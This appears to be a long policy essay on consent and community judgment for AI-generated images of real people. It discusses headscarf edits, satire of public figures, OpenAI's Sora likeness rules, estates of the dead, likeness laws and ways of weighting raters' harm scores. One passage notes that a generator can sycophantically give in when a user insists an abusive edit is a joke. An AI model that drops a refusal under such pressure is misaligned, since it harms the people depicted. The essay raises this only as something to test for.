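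A woman and the uncle who threatens her could both tell a provider that a picture of her without a headscarf is deeply shameful in their community. Both statements are evidence that the picture endangers her. But she wants it gone because of that danger, while he wants the power to decide how she lives. The provider can act on the danger by refusing the picture unless she approves it, and it should give her uncle no say in her decision.

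The image is also only one way to expose her. The Law Commission points out that someone can do the same by revealing her dating profile or telling her family where she is. House of Lords amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, listed by the House of Commons Library, introduced a statutory definition of honour-based abuse that doesn't depend on pictures.

### A woman who no longer covers her hair

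Suppose a woman of 30 wore a headscarf from the age of 14 and gave it up last year. Her favourite photo of herself, taken at her sister's graduation, shows her wearing it. She uploads the photo and asks for the same picture with her hair uncovered.

When a woman asks a provider to remove the headscarf from a photo of herself, her request looks the same as one from a man who wants to humiliate her. What Muslim women have told the provider about headscarves gives it good reason to check who is asking. If she takes a selfie that matches the face in the photo, she should get her picture. The edit probably wouldn't count as intimate under the Australian clause, because she no longer wears a headscarf in public, and she has consented in any case.

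A Muslim woman who has stopped covering her hair might post an AI-generated picture of how she now looks. Her parents may be hurt, and a mosque may regard the picture as a bad example, especially if she posts it with an essay on why she stopped. Other Muslims can answer the essay, but their disapproval gives them no claim to stop a truthful picture of her. Showing one Muslim woman with uncovered hair doesn't demean the others. Some people hostile to Muslims might share the picture with approval, and she may regret that, but she isn't responsible for how they interpret her life.

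The woman's permission covers only her, so if her sister stands beside her in the photo and still wears a headscarf, the provider must leave the sister's headscarf alone. Her permission also doesn't extend to requests from other people. The provider should refuse a cousin who wants the same edit to show relatives who don't yet know she has stopped wearing a headscarf, even if he correctly says that she goes out without one every day. An aunt who wants to put the headscarf back for a family album also needs the woman's approval.

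### Defining categories or vetoing pictures

A community could help define which edits need consent, or it could approve or refuse individual pictures. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests to remove headscarves from photos of real women, 900 from strangers without consent and 100 from women editing photos of themselves. If a community body vetoes all such pictures, it stops both groups. If the community instead persuades the provider to treat these edits as intimate and require consent, and a face match passes 95% of the women and 1% of the strangers, 95 women and nine strangers get their pictures. These figures are invented, but a blanket veto would block every woman who wants such a picture of herself, whatever the real figures are.

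The body could try to avoid this by reviewing each request and approving those from the women themselves. But then somebody from a woman's community would see her photo and learn that she had stopped wearing a headscarf, possibly before she had told her family. The review could cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. Reviewing each request would also be slow, and a woman with a Muslim father and a Hindu mother might find two bodies claiming to decide for her.

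Helping to define categories avoids most of these problems. Community members can discuss a type of edit without seeing anyone's photo, and the provider can publish their disagreements and revise the category as customs change. In a submission on Australia's online safety legislation, the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab recommended that communities set basic safety expectations democratically. A provider may consult communities and then ignore them, so it should publish what they asked for and explain any refusal.

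For pictures of living adults, a community's judgment should help decide when the provider has to ask the person depicted, whose answer should be final. A community veto over a single image is easiest to defend when the person has died, lived under a custom that restricts such images, and left no wish to the contrary.

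## How much say should public figures, and the families of the dead, have?

People who hold power have a weaker claim than the classmate to control pictures of themselves, because a head of government who could veto the shoe-polishing picture could veto any other criticism. That reason doesn't cover sexual images. Voters learn nothing about a politician's work from a realistic nude of her, and she didn't agree to appear in one by standing for office. The dead can't object, so someone else has to speak for them, and that person may also have their own feelings or money at stake.

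### What fame changes

Fame weakens a person's claim to a say over AI-generated images of them, but how much depends on what they are famous for. Ministers make decisions that bind other people, so satirists have good reason to target almost anything they do in office. Actors have no such power, though comedians still need to be free to mock their performances. Actors also earn their living from their faces and voices, so a generated performance can compete with their real ones. A woman known for surviving a shooting didn't seek attention, and journalists can report what happened to her without inventing pictures of her.

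Fame makes little difference to how sexual images are judged in these cases. Respondents in the ten-country survey judged paying for a deepfake of a celebrity almost exactly as harshly as paying for one of an ordinary person. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, ruled in 2024 that Meta should remove sexual fakes of two famous women. An actress who has done a nude scene has agreed only to that scene. Jokes that are both sexual and political are harder to classify, and the leading American court decision on satire concerned such a joke.

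### Two parodies in court

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock Campari advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to recall that his "first time" was a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim, because no reasonable reader would have believed the story, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

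The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It accepted that the law can normally punish someone who sets out to cause severe distress, but reasoned that political cartoonists often mean to hurt and that a rule against hurtful motives would expose them to lawsuits. Falwell argued that this parody was so outrageous that a court could treat it differently from an ordinary cartoon. The justices doubted that anyone could draw that line, since jurors would decide what was outrageous by their own tastes and opinions. They didn't doubt Falwell's distress, but held that a public figure who sues over such a parody must also show that it contained a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Falwell couldn't, because nobody had believed the advertisement.

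The magazine had printed words beside an ordinary portrait. A lifelike video of the scene those words described would show an invented view of Falwell's body, even to viewers who knew it was fake. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether the American constitution protects a realistic sexual fake with a political point, though a satirist can usually make the point without one.

Generated voices and faces also make it more likely that someone will believe a parody. During the 2024 election campaign, the satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. A California law, AB 2839, prohibited digitally made election content that a reasonable person would take for authentic and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received such content could sue. Kohls challenged the law, and Judge John Mendez held it unconstitutional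 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

Mendez agreed that election deepfakes are dangerous and cited fake calls in Joe Biden's voice that told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and not those that helped one, so it favoured one side of an argument. It also let nearly anyone act as a "censorship czar", whereas only the person harmed can sue for defamation. Mendez thought California could have used narrower measures, such as a ban on false information about when and where to vote.

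Judge Mendez also found harm to a candidate's chances too vague a standard, because it depends on who is watching. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and alienate everyone else. California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label, which Mendez wrote "would kill the joke" and which would have filled the whole screen in many videos.

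The argument about favouring one side is strong, but Mendez's confidence in fact-checking is less convincing. The state's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract, but the judge preferred the plaintiffs' expert's evidence about Grok and Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for one another. Neither would help much against a fake that reached voters on the morning of an election. The ruling stops California from enforcing AB 2839 only against the named plaintiffs, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. Earlier that month, according to Legal Newsline, Mendez had decided a case about a companion law without ruling on free speech. Neither he nor the Supreme Court limited what images a private company may refuse to generate.

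### Who decides whether a picture is satire?

If the target decided, only satire that didn't bother the target would be left. The politician in the shoe-polishing picture has a strong incentive to call it a lie, and will probably believe what she says. She does have useful evidence, such as whether she has ever met the oil executive, which bears on whether the picture could mislead. But she can't know better than anyone else whether viewers understand that it's a joke.

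The requester is no more reliable, because anyone can call a fraud a joke after someone objects. Viewers remain the best evidence of how a picture comes across, and in Falwell's case a jury roughly stood in for them. The Harris video shows why viewers may not give a clear answer. California argued that a voter could have taken it for real, and Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for authentic recordings, although others plainly understood it. No court has said how many viewers must be mistaken before a parody counts as a deception.

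A provider can reduce the number of viewers who are fooled without printing a warning across the picture. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI embedded invisible signals and data about the video's origin in every file, alongside a visible mark. Invisible data doesn't spoil the joke, but it helps only viewers whose software reads it.

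The defence of satire needs a public role to comment on. The student could call the bikini picture satire, but his classmate governs nobody.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

When OpenAI released its 4o image generator in March 2025, it replaced its general restrictions on depicting public figures with an opt-out list. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang explained that the company didn't want to judge who was "important enough" to protect. The list protected only people who knew about it, and in April an article from the Australian university UTS (2025) observed that the country's politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

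By July, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. For pictures made from a text prompt alone, it directed public figures to a form if they objected. Users therefore needed a senator's permission to edit her photo, but she had to submit the form to stop them from generating pictures of her from text.

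OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 that autumn, with an app that let people record themselves and choose who could put them in videos. Users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, and two large talent agencies also protested. One of them, United Talent Agency, called the use of its clients' likenesses without consent or payment "exploitation, not innovation". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the union, said rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material.

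MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that on 20 October OpenAI promised stronger barriers against copying anyone's voice or likeness without express consent, and quick answers to complaints. The joint statement from OpenAI, Cranston and the union said that opt-in had been the policy for voices and likenesses from the start, although news reports described the promise as a move to opt-in. If opt-in was already the policy, the company mainly improved its enforcement, and did so after complaints from people with agents and a union. OpenAI more clearly reversed its position on copyright. It had at first expected studios to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Blocks Users From Making AI Videos of Martin Luther King Jr* notes that it later abandoned that approach.

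Sora's rules did not last long after the argument about them. In a safety note published on 23 March 2026, *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI promised that people could withdraw access to their likeness at any time and that it would try to block other depictions of public figures. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora would close. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the website and app, and 24 September for the version developers could build into their own software.

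OpenAI's general rules, the *Usage policies* (2026), prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also forbid harassment, defamation, non-consensual intimate content and political campaigning. The current version took effect on 20 November. A separate change to the company's service terms in October requires express consent before anyone reproduces a person's voice, according to *Public Image No Rights Outside Services*, a page from ConductAtlas, which monitors such documents.

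The rule on likenesses makes no exception for public figures and doesn't mention an opt-out list. It requires a depicted person's consent only if viewers could take the picture for real. A shoe-polishing picture of a politician therefore needs the politician's permission if it looks like a news photo, but not if it's obviously absurd. OpenAI decides whether a picture could be taken for real. The rule doesn't protect people from pictures that humiliate them without fooling anyone, so they have to rely on the bans on harassment and intimate content.

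### What opt-out and opt-in ask of people

Under an opt-out system, companies treat a town councillor who has never heard of image generators as willing to be depicted until she opts out. To do that, she has to learn that the product exists, find the form, decide whether she counts as a public figure and prove who she is. She may also have to supply photos so that the software can recognise her. She then has to repeat the process for every other generator, including those that companies release next year.

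An opt-in rule protects a public figure without her having to do anything, but it also blocks pictures she wouldn't mind. A retired footballer might be delighted to appear in fans' birthday pictures, but he can't opt in to a product he has never heard of. As with private people, the default should depend on whether it would be worse to wrongly allow an image or wrongly block it. That favours opt-in for sexual images and for convincing fakes of people saying things they never said, while opt-out is tolerable for a footballer on a birthday card.

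Neither system suits political criticism, because both give the politician a veto. OpenAI's form of July 2025 didn't distinguish between uses, so a president could apparently have used it to stop satire along with everything else. Powerful people may not need a form. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, sympathised with families who objected to videos of their relatives, but worried that Donald Trump could pressure AI companies into protecting him in the same way.

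### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

Sora's restrictions on depicting living people didn't protect the dead. Gizmodo reports that users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and wrestling Malcolm X. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, had asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. King's daughter Bernice replied that she felt the same about her father and added, "Please stop." Fortune (2025) reported her complaint that users were treating his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way.

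In mid-October 2025, at the request of the company that manages King's estate, OpenAI paused all generation of his likeness. The two companies' joint statement acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. Under the statement, estates could ask OpenAI not to use a likeness, so an estate that made no request had no protection. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* instead read the statement as letting users depict historical figures if their estates agreed. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, observed that Sora still allowed depictions of celebrities as long as they were dead. OpenAI's current usage policies don't mention estates or the dead.

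### For whom do relatives speak?

A daughter who objects to a video of her dead father may be reporting what he would have wanted. Her evidence can be very good because she knew him, and it matters if people can have interests that outlive them, as Feinberg believed. But a document he left is better evidence. Robin Williams signed a trust that restricted commercial use of his likeness for 25 years after his death, so nobody has to ask his children to guess his views on that subject.

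Zelda Williams may also be speaking for herself. Strangers kept sending her videos that plainly distressed her, and she called them "horrible slop". People who send such videos to a grieving daughter treat her badly, whatever her father would have thought of the videos. Her grief is a good reason to leave her alone and keep the videos out of her feed, but a weaker reason to stop a historian from depicting a dead public figure in a film she doesn't have to watch.

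Estates also have money at stake. In 2018 the King estate's licensing company let the truck maker Ram use one of King's sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement, though elsewhere in the sermon he had criticised the way advertisers persuade people to buy cars. An estate can reasonably expect payment when someone uses a dead person's face to sell a product. But an estate's control can also make history harder to portray. The makers of *Selma*, a 2014 film about King, had to write substitute speeches because the estate had licensed another studio to film the real ones. Copyright in King's words caused that problem, and an equally broad right to control the use of his face could cause similar ones.

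Relatives don't always agree. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate sued his daughter Bernice in 2014 for his Nobel medal and travelling Bible, which her two brothers had voted to sell against her wishes. In 2025 she and the estate wanted the same thing from OpenAI. If they had disagreed, the company would probably have followed the estate because the estate owned the rights. But the right to sign a contract doesn't show who best understands what King would have wanted. When relatives disagree, a provider should look first for anything the dead person wrote or said. If there is nothing, it should not automatically favour any relative's guess.

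Many dead people have no estate and nobody to complain for them. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* raised the question of who gets protection from synthetic resurrection. If protection depends on a request from an estate, a sharecropper in a photograph from 1930 gets none. Providers could instead set a minimum for everyone who has died in living memory, banning sexual images, racist degradation, and fakes that viewers would take for genuine records. That minimum would have barred the video of King making monkey noises before his daughter saw it. The video also insulted living Black people, who could object even if his family didn't.

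### Laws that treat a face as property

American states protect likenesses mainly through the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The right differs from state to state and doesn't always survive death. In California, heirs hold it for 70 years (WYSU, 2025), but only if the dead person's likeness had commercial value. In most of the United States, nobody can sue for libel on behalf of the dead, so the best claim for a family upset by a false and insulting video may be for lost licensing fees.

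Denmark's proposal would instead forbid anyone to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without permission, whether or not the person is famous. The protection would last for the person's life and 50 years afterwards. People could use the EU's Digital Services Act to report unauthorised imitations to platforms as illegal content (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Satire would be exempt unless it amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests. According to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*, the Danish culture ministry expects the law to cover some caricatures, depending on their content and context. So a court could find that a picture was satire and still prohibit it. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) still described the law as a draft, expected to take effect on 1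 July.

The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May 2026, would give everyone a national property right in highly realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. It covers making a copy available to the public, so the student who keeps his picture to himself would not be liable under it. It exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, unless the copy shows sexually explicit conduct. Providers of general-purpose generators would mostly escape liability, because the bill targets tools designed to copy specific people.

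| | California's right after death | Danish draft | NO FAKES bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Still a draft on 1 June 2026 | Blocked in the Senate on 30 September 2026 |
| Whom it covers | People whose likeness had commercial value | Everyone | Everyone |
| Length after death | 70 years | 50 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if public commercial use continues |
| Satire | Usually protected as free speech | Exempt unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | Exempt unless sexually explicit |

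The bill's most contested part is its removal system. A platform that receives a valid notice must take the copy down as soon as it feasibly can, or risk liability. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* of a "heckler's veto", because platforms would remove lawful satire to be safe. Senator Chris Coons, one of the sponsors, replied that the bill protects parody and lets users contest a removal, as CyberScoop reported. But users can contest a removal only after the picture is gone, and a joke about a debate loses most of its point within a week. A court would have the final say on whether the exemption applies, but in practice the target of the satire would often decide whether it stays up before a court considers it.

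The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version on 18 June. On 30 September its other main sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz blocked it. Cruz asked whether the bill would catch the AI videos that Trump shares or satire from *The Onion*, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

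Critics object that property rights in a face mainly serve celebrities. Supporters quoted in MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) answer that the right would belong to every American, "not just celebrities". Their answer is partly convincing for living people. If the student posted a realistic sexual fake of the classmate, she could send a notice, and the largest platforms would have to block later uploads of the same file. But few private people could afford to sue, and a right to license one's face is worth little to someone whose face no company would pay to use.

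On protection after death, the critics have the better argument. The bill protects a dead person's likeness for only ten years unless the owner shows that it is still in public commercial use. A film star's estate can keep renewing the protection for decades, but a schoolteacher's family would have no commercial use to show. The owner can also sell the right after the person's death, perhaps to a company whose staff never met them. A sale like that makes sense for a trademark, but less sense for the right to decide how a dead person appears, because the buyer may know nothing about what that person wanted.

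### The grandmother in the wedding photo

The bride's grandmother held no office, so nobody needs a picture of her for public debate. The bride wants one because she misses her. Her uncle says his mother would have hated it. If she once told him never to let anyone recreate her with a computer, the bride should respect that refusal. If he is only inferring it from her dislike of cameras, the bride also knew her and can reasonably infer something else. If he means that he can't bear to look at the picture himself, the bride can leave it out of the album she gives him.

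Neither the Danish draft nor the NO FAKES bill would stop the bride from keeping the picture at home. If she posted it publicly, the Danish rule would require consent that her grandmother can no longer give, so her heirs would presumably have to decide. Under the American bill, the right to decide would pass by will or under the ordinary rules of inheritance, so the uncle might inherit it even though he hadn't spoken to his mother for years.

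A provider can't investigate any of this before it produces a wedding photo, and the likely harm is too small to justify refusing everyone who asks. It can let the bride make the picture and give the uncle a way to object if she publishes it. His objection would be stronger if she asked for a video of the grandmother blessing the marriage, because the video would attribute to the grandmother an opinion she may never have held.

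## How can conflicting judgments be combined into one rule?

The provider of an image generator must either allow or block a request, so it has to turn conflicting judgments into a single yes or no. Suppose a man uploads a stranger's photo and asks the generator to remove her headscarf. To set a rule for such edits, the provider has 100 raters score the result for harm from 0 to 4, and it will block the edit if the combined score reaches 2. The 90 non-Muslim raters give an average score of 1.0, and the 10 Muslim raters give an average of 3.5. The woman in the photo, who was not asked, would give it a 4. These figures are hypothetical, and the gap between the groups is much wider than the average differences between ethnic groups in the ratings that Rastogi and colleagues collected.

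### Averages and majorities

The simplest method is to average the 100 scores. The non-Muslim raters' scores total 90 and the Muslim raters' scores total 35, so the average is 1.25 and the provider allows the edit. Adding the woman's own score would raise the average only to 1.28.

A majority vote first turns each score into a yes or no. If all ten Muslim raters and 20 of the others score the edit 2 or higher, it passes by 70 votes to 30. Voting also doesn't account for how strongly people object, since a score of 2 counts the same as a score of 4.

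Both methods work well when a question has one right answer and raters make unrelated mistakes. If 100 people count the fingers on a generated hand, a few will miscount, but they probably won't all make the same mistake. *Dealing with Disagreements*, a 2021 paper, argues that subjective rating tasks often have no single right answer, and that a rater's judgments of different items tend to share the same bias. Different raters can also share a blind spot. If the 90 non-Muslim raters don't know what a headscarf means to the women who wear one, asking another 900 people like them won't help.

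In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how researchers label data. They conclude that majority voting treats minority views as errors, and that common quality checks make this worse, because a team can raise its agreement score by removing the raters who disagree. They also describe workers who hide their own opinions and guess what the client wants, for fear of losing their pay. No formula can fix that, because the scores aren't the raters' real judgments. But some disagreement is carelessness, so a provider still needs ways to catch people who click at random.

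*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement when training language models. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than majority voting did, and nearly six times as much as requiring full consensus. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all. This is a good reason to prefer averages to votes, although a plain average would still allow the headscarf edit. The experiment measured toxicity in text, not whether each method treated minorities fairly.

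### Equal weight for each group

The provider could instead average each group separately and then average the two results. That gives (1.0 + 3.5) / 2 = 2.25, so the provider blocks the edit. Each Muslim rater now counts as much as nine of the others.

This method works only if the provider has divided people into the right groups. Suppose it splits the 90 non-Muslim raters into nine groups of ten, perhaps by religion, and each group averages 1.0. Weighting the ten groups equally then gives an average of (9 × 1.0 + 3.5) / 10 = 1.25, so the edit passes again even though no rating has changed.

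A few mistakes in a small group can also change the result. If two of the ten Muslim raters click 0 by mistake and the other eight still average 3.5, their group's average drops to 2.8. The combined score drops to 1.9, and the edit passes. Two such mistakes among the other 90 raters would barely change the score. A provider that gives a small group more weight should therefore recruit more of its members.

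*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree with one another and trains models on those groups. On text, this predicted ratings better than majority voting or a separate model for each rater. Grouping by agreement is attractive because people of the same ethnicity or religion often disagree. But the raters who most dislike headscarf edits might include few Muslims, and their agreement wouldn't give them a special right to decide.

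### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a method that makes whoever runs a filter choose the mix of people openly. They tested it on toxic comments, using 107,620 social media posts that 17,280 people had rated from 0 to 4. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will enjoy.
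2. The operator fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by specifying traits such as gender, race or politics.
3. The software picks raters at random who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median of their averages, so that a few unusual juries don't decide the result.

The software can also show the operator the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. For the headscarf edit, a jury with four typical Muslim raters and eight typical non-Muslim ones would average 1.83 and allow it. Replacing just one non-Muslim juror with a Muslim one would raise the average to 2.04 and block it.

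The method assumes that the data include enough people of each kind and that the model predicts their ratings well. Gordon and colleagues found that the model's predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that ignores who is rating. The improvement was larger for Black raters, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

They also asked 18 content moderators to design juries for an online community and could analyse 16 of the designs. Non-white people's share of these juries was 2.9 times their share of the original raters. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, especially on comments that raters disagreed about. This shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

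A newer model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested. It improved most on safety ratings, where people disagreed a lot. Better predictions make the first step more reliable, but the operator still has to decide whom to put on the jury.

### Predicting the targeted group's view

An operator may not realise which group a comment attacks, or may pick jurors who share the operator's own opinion. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to automate the choice of jurors. One model predicts which group a text demeans. Another predicts how each rater would score the text, using the rater's demographics and answers to a survey about online life. Together, the models estimate how raters from the targeted group would score the text. This method assumes that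 members of that group are the best judges of whether the text harms the group.

Using the same rated comments as Gordon and colleagues, they cut the error in predicting individual ratings by 22% and in predicting how much raters disagree by 33%. For the targeted group's average rating, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Identifying the targeted group was harder. In a sample of 100 comments, the model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. A third of the groups it missed were racial and nearly a quarter were religious. If a similar system for images misread the headscarf edit as aimed at women in general, it would rely on the wrong people's judgments.

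Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to decide which cases need human review or more raters from a particular group. They warn against replacing real people with a model, partly because a predicted average can make a divided group look united. They also found that race, social media use and a person's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted ratings about as well as a full set of demographic details, so researchers could collect less personal information.

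All the methods so far, apart from majority voting, come down to the same calculation when applied to the headscarf edit. They differ in how much weight they give the Muslim raters:

| Method | Weight given to Muslim raters | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 1.25 | Allowed |
| Jury with four Muslim members out of 12 | 33% | 1.83 | Allowed |
| Jury with five Muslim members out of 12 | 42% | 2.04 | Blocked |
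| Equal weight for the two groups | 50% | 2.25 | Blocked |
| Targeted group only | 100% | 3.50 | Blocked |

The result changes at a weight of 40%, because 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.0. This calculation is not a reason to choose a weight above or below 40%.

### Letting raters talk to one another

Raters might change their scores after discussion. Munir and colleagues describe research in conflict zones where raters disagreed about as much as 71% of possible hate speech. Local experts had to discuss the context to resolve their disagreements. A Muslim rater could explain to the others why the headscarf edit is more than a change of hairstyle. If that raised the non-Muslim average from 1.0 to 1.9, even the plain average would reach 2.06, which is enough to block the edit.

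Relying on discussion assumes that people respond to good reasons and not just to whoever is most confident. Ten people who disagree with the other 90 may also keep quiet. Discussion is too slow for every request, but a provider could use it to write the rule for a whole type of edit. Jury learning can't replace discussion, because the simulated jurors never hear one another's reasons.

### Separate checks for separate communities

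The research on juries and targeted groups used text, but *Harm is not Universal* studies images and argues that a provider shouldn't merge different communities' standards at all. Its researchers worked with disability experts to list six kinds of harmful depiction for each of two communities. The list for blind people and people with low vision includes needless eye coverings, and the list for people with dwarfism includes making adults look like children. Leading filters passed all the test images, but the experts found that 32.2% of the images for the first community and 37.5% of the images for the second broke that community's guidelines.

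Under this approach, an image fails if it breaks the relevant community's guidelines, no matter how few outsiders object. The underlying assumption is that one group's indifference can't cancel out harm to another.

Software doesn't yet apply such guidelines reliably. The researchers scored models on a measure that combines how many harmful images a model catches with how often its warnings are correct, where 1 is perfect. Most models scored close to zero when given only the guidelines. Turning the guidelines into yes-or-no questions raised the best score to 0.78 for images of people with dwarfism, but no method scored above about 0.50 for blindness and low vision. Filters for more familiar harms reach about 0.9. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

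Guidelines also change. When the researchers deleted one harm from a list, models trained on the old list still flagged some images for that harm, and their detection of the other harms changed too. A provider might have to retrain its filter whenever a community revised its guidelines. The paper leaves open who should be allowed to revise them.

Adding more communities can also cause more harmless pictures to be flagged by mistake. If a provider ran 20 separate checks on every picture, and each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pictures at random, about a third of harmless pictures would fail at least one check. Applying each community's guidelines only to pictures of its members would avoid most of these mistakes, but the software would then have to guess a stranger's disability or religion from a photo, which is intrusive and often impossible.

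Another approach adapts the limits to each user. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes growing interest in such personalised safety, including filters that follow rules set by the user. This makes sense for someone who doesn't want to see violence. But for pictures of other people, it would let the man who wants the headscarf removed decide whether removing it is acceptable.

A good rule can also fail when a user argues with the software. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a system's answers can cover a wide range of views across its users even if it gives in to each user who pushes back. A provider that has given Muslim women's views extra weight therefore needs to check that its software still refuses after the man insists he's only joking.

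### Why a veto needs limits

Giving the depicted person a veto makes the raters' scores irrelevant. If the woman hasn't agreed to the headscarf edit, the software refuses. This rule assumes the decision is hers, which is plausible for a stranger's edit to her body or religious dress.

Suppose someone asks for the shoe-polishing scene as an obvious political cartoon. The raters give it an average of 0.5, while the politician gives it 4. A veto would block the cartoon, and so would giving the politician half the weight, because (0.5 + 4) / 2 = 2.25. The headscarf edit received the same score when both groups had equal weight, so no threshold could allow one and block the other.

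The scores don't reflect that the cartoon is political criticism. The provider therefore has to decide which types of picture need consent, and exempt satire, before it collects any scores.

Weighted scores also give raters a reason to exaggerate. If the Muslim raters thought an edit deserved 2.5, equal weighting would give 1.75 and the edit would be allowed. If they all said 4 instead, they could raise the result to 2.5 and block it. Raters who wanted the edit allowed could give it 0. A veto removes this incentive because a mild refusal has the same effect as an angry one, but the depicted person can still refuse for a bad reason.

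### What makes one harm worse than another?

A score of 4 from a politician and a score of 4 from a private woman may describe very different harms. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, interviewed 52 people about what makes harm more serious and had them rank 20 categories of content. Forty were experts in fields such as moderation policy and mental health, and 12 were ordinary social media users. The framework distinguishes physical, emotional, relational and financial harm, where relational harm means damage to someone's reputation or relationships. It also lists eight dimensions that affect severity:

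- whose perspective someone takes
- the actor's apparent intent
- whether the people harmed had a choice
- the personal experience of whoever is judging
- how many people take part or suffer
- how urgently someone needs to act
- how vulnerable the people harmed are
- whether the harm happens in public or private

The discussion adds the medium, since most participants thought images were worse than text.

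Harm can be judged from the perspective of the actor who causes it, a viewer who witnesses it or the target. Participants usually thought the target suffered most, which supports giving special attention to the depicted person's account. They treated the actor only as a source of harm. That works for ranking abusive posts, but a provider also has to consider what requesters, such as the woman with the mastectomy, lose when it wrongly refuses them.

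The other dimensions help explain why the politician's 4 should have less effect. The politician chose public office and has considerable power, whereas the woman in the headscarf did nothing to invite the edit and may face harassment because of it. But the framework doesn't give the dimensions numerical weights. It also can't settle how serious the student's secret picture is, because participants disagreed about whether harm was worse in public or in private.

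Some participants' reasoning would also make a poor rule. One man ranked non-consensual sexual images as less severe because he would blame himself for sharing private pictures with the wrong person. A provider that followed his reasoning would give less protection to people who had trusted a partner.

### Why should some people have more say?

The usual reason for giving the depicted person more say is that the picture affects her most. This reflects what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. In its simplest form, the principle includes too many people, because the requester and millions of Muslim strangers are affected too. A more plausible version gives people more say when they have more at stake. The woman in the photo has so much more at stake than any rater that this version nearly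 gives her a veto. The politician also has a lot at stake, but so do voters who need to be able to criticise their government. Someone still has to estimate those stakes, which are often what people disagreed about in the first place.

Knowledge is a separate reason to give someone's judgment more weight as evidence, though it doesn't give them a right to decide. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group usually have the most relevant experience as well as the most at stake. But a Muslim man, though part of the targeted group, may know little about what it is like for a woman when someone uncovers her hair in a picture, while a non-Muslim counsellor who works with harassed women may know a great deal. Munir and colleagues therefore criticise using race, age or gender as a substitute for expertise and recommend matching raters to tasks by experience.

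The moderators who designed juries gave similar reasons. Seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, six mentioned its marginalisation or past harm, and four said the sample comments had targeted it. Vulnerability is a good reason to take more care, since a picture that one woman can laugh off may put another in danger. But it doesn't make someone's judgment more accurate. A seven-year-old is very vulnerable and may see nothing wrong with a dangerous picture. A provider should account for that vulnerability by blocking such pictures more readily, not by counting the child's score several times.

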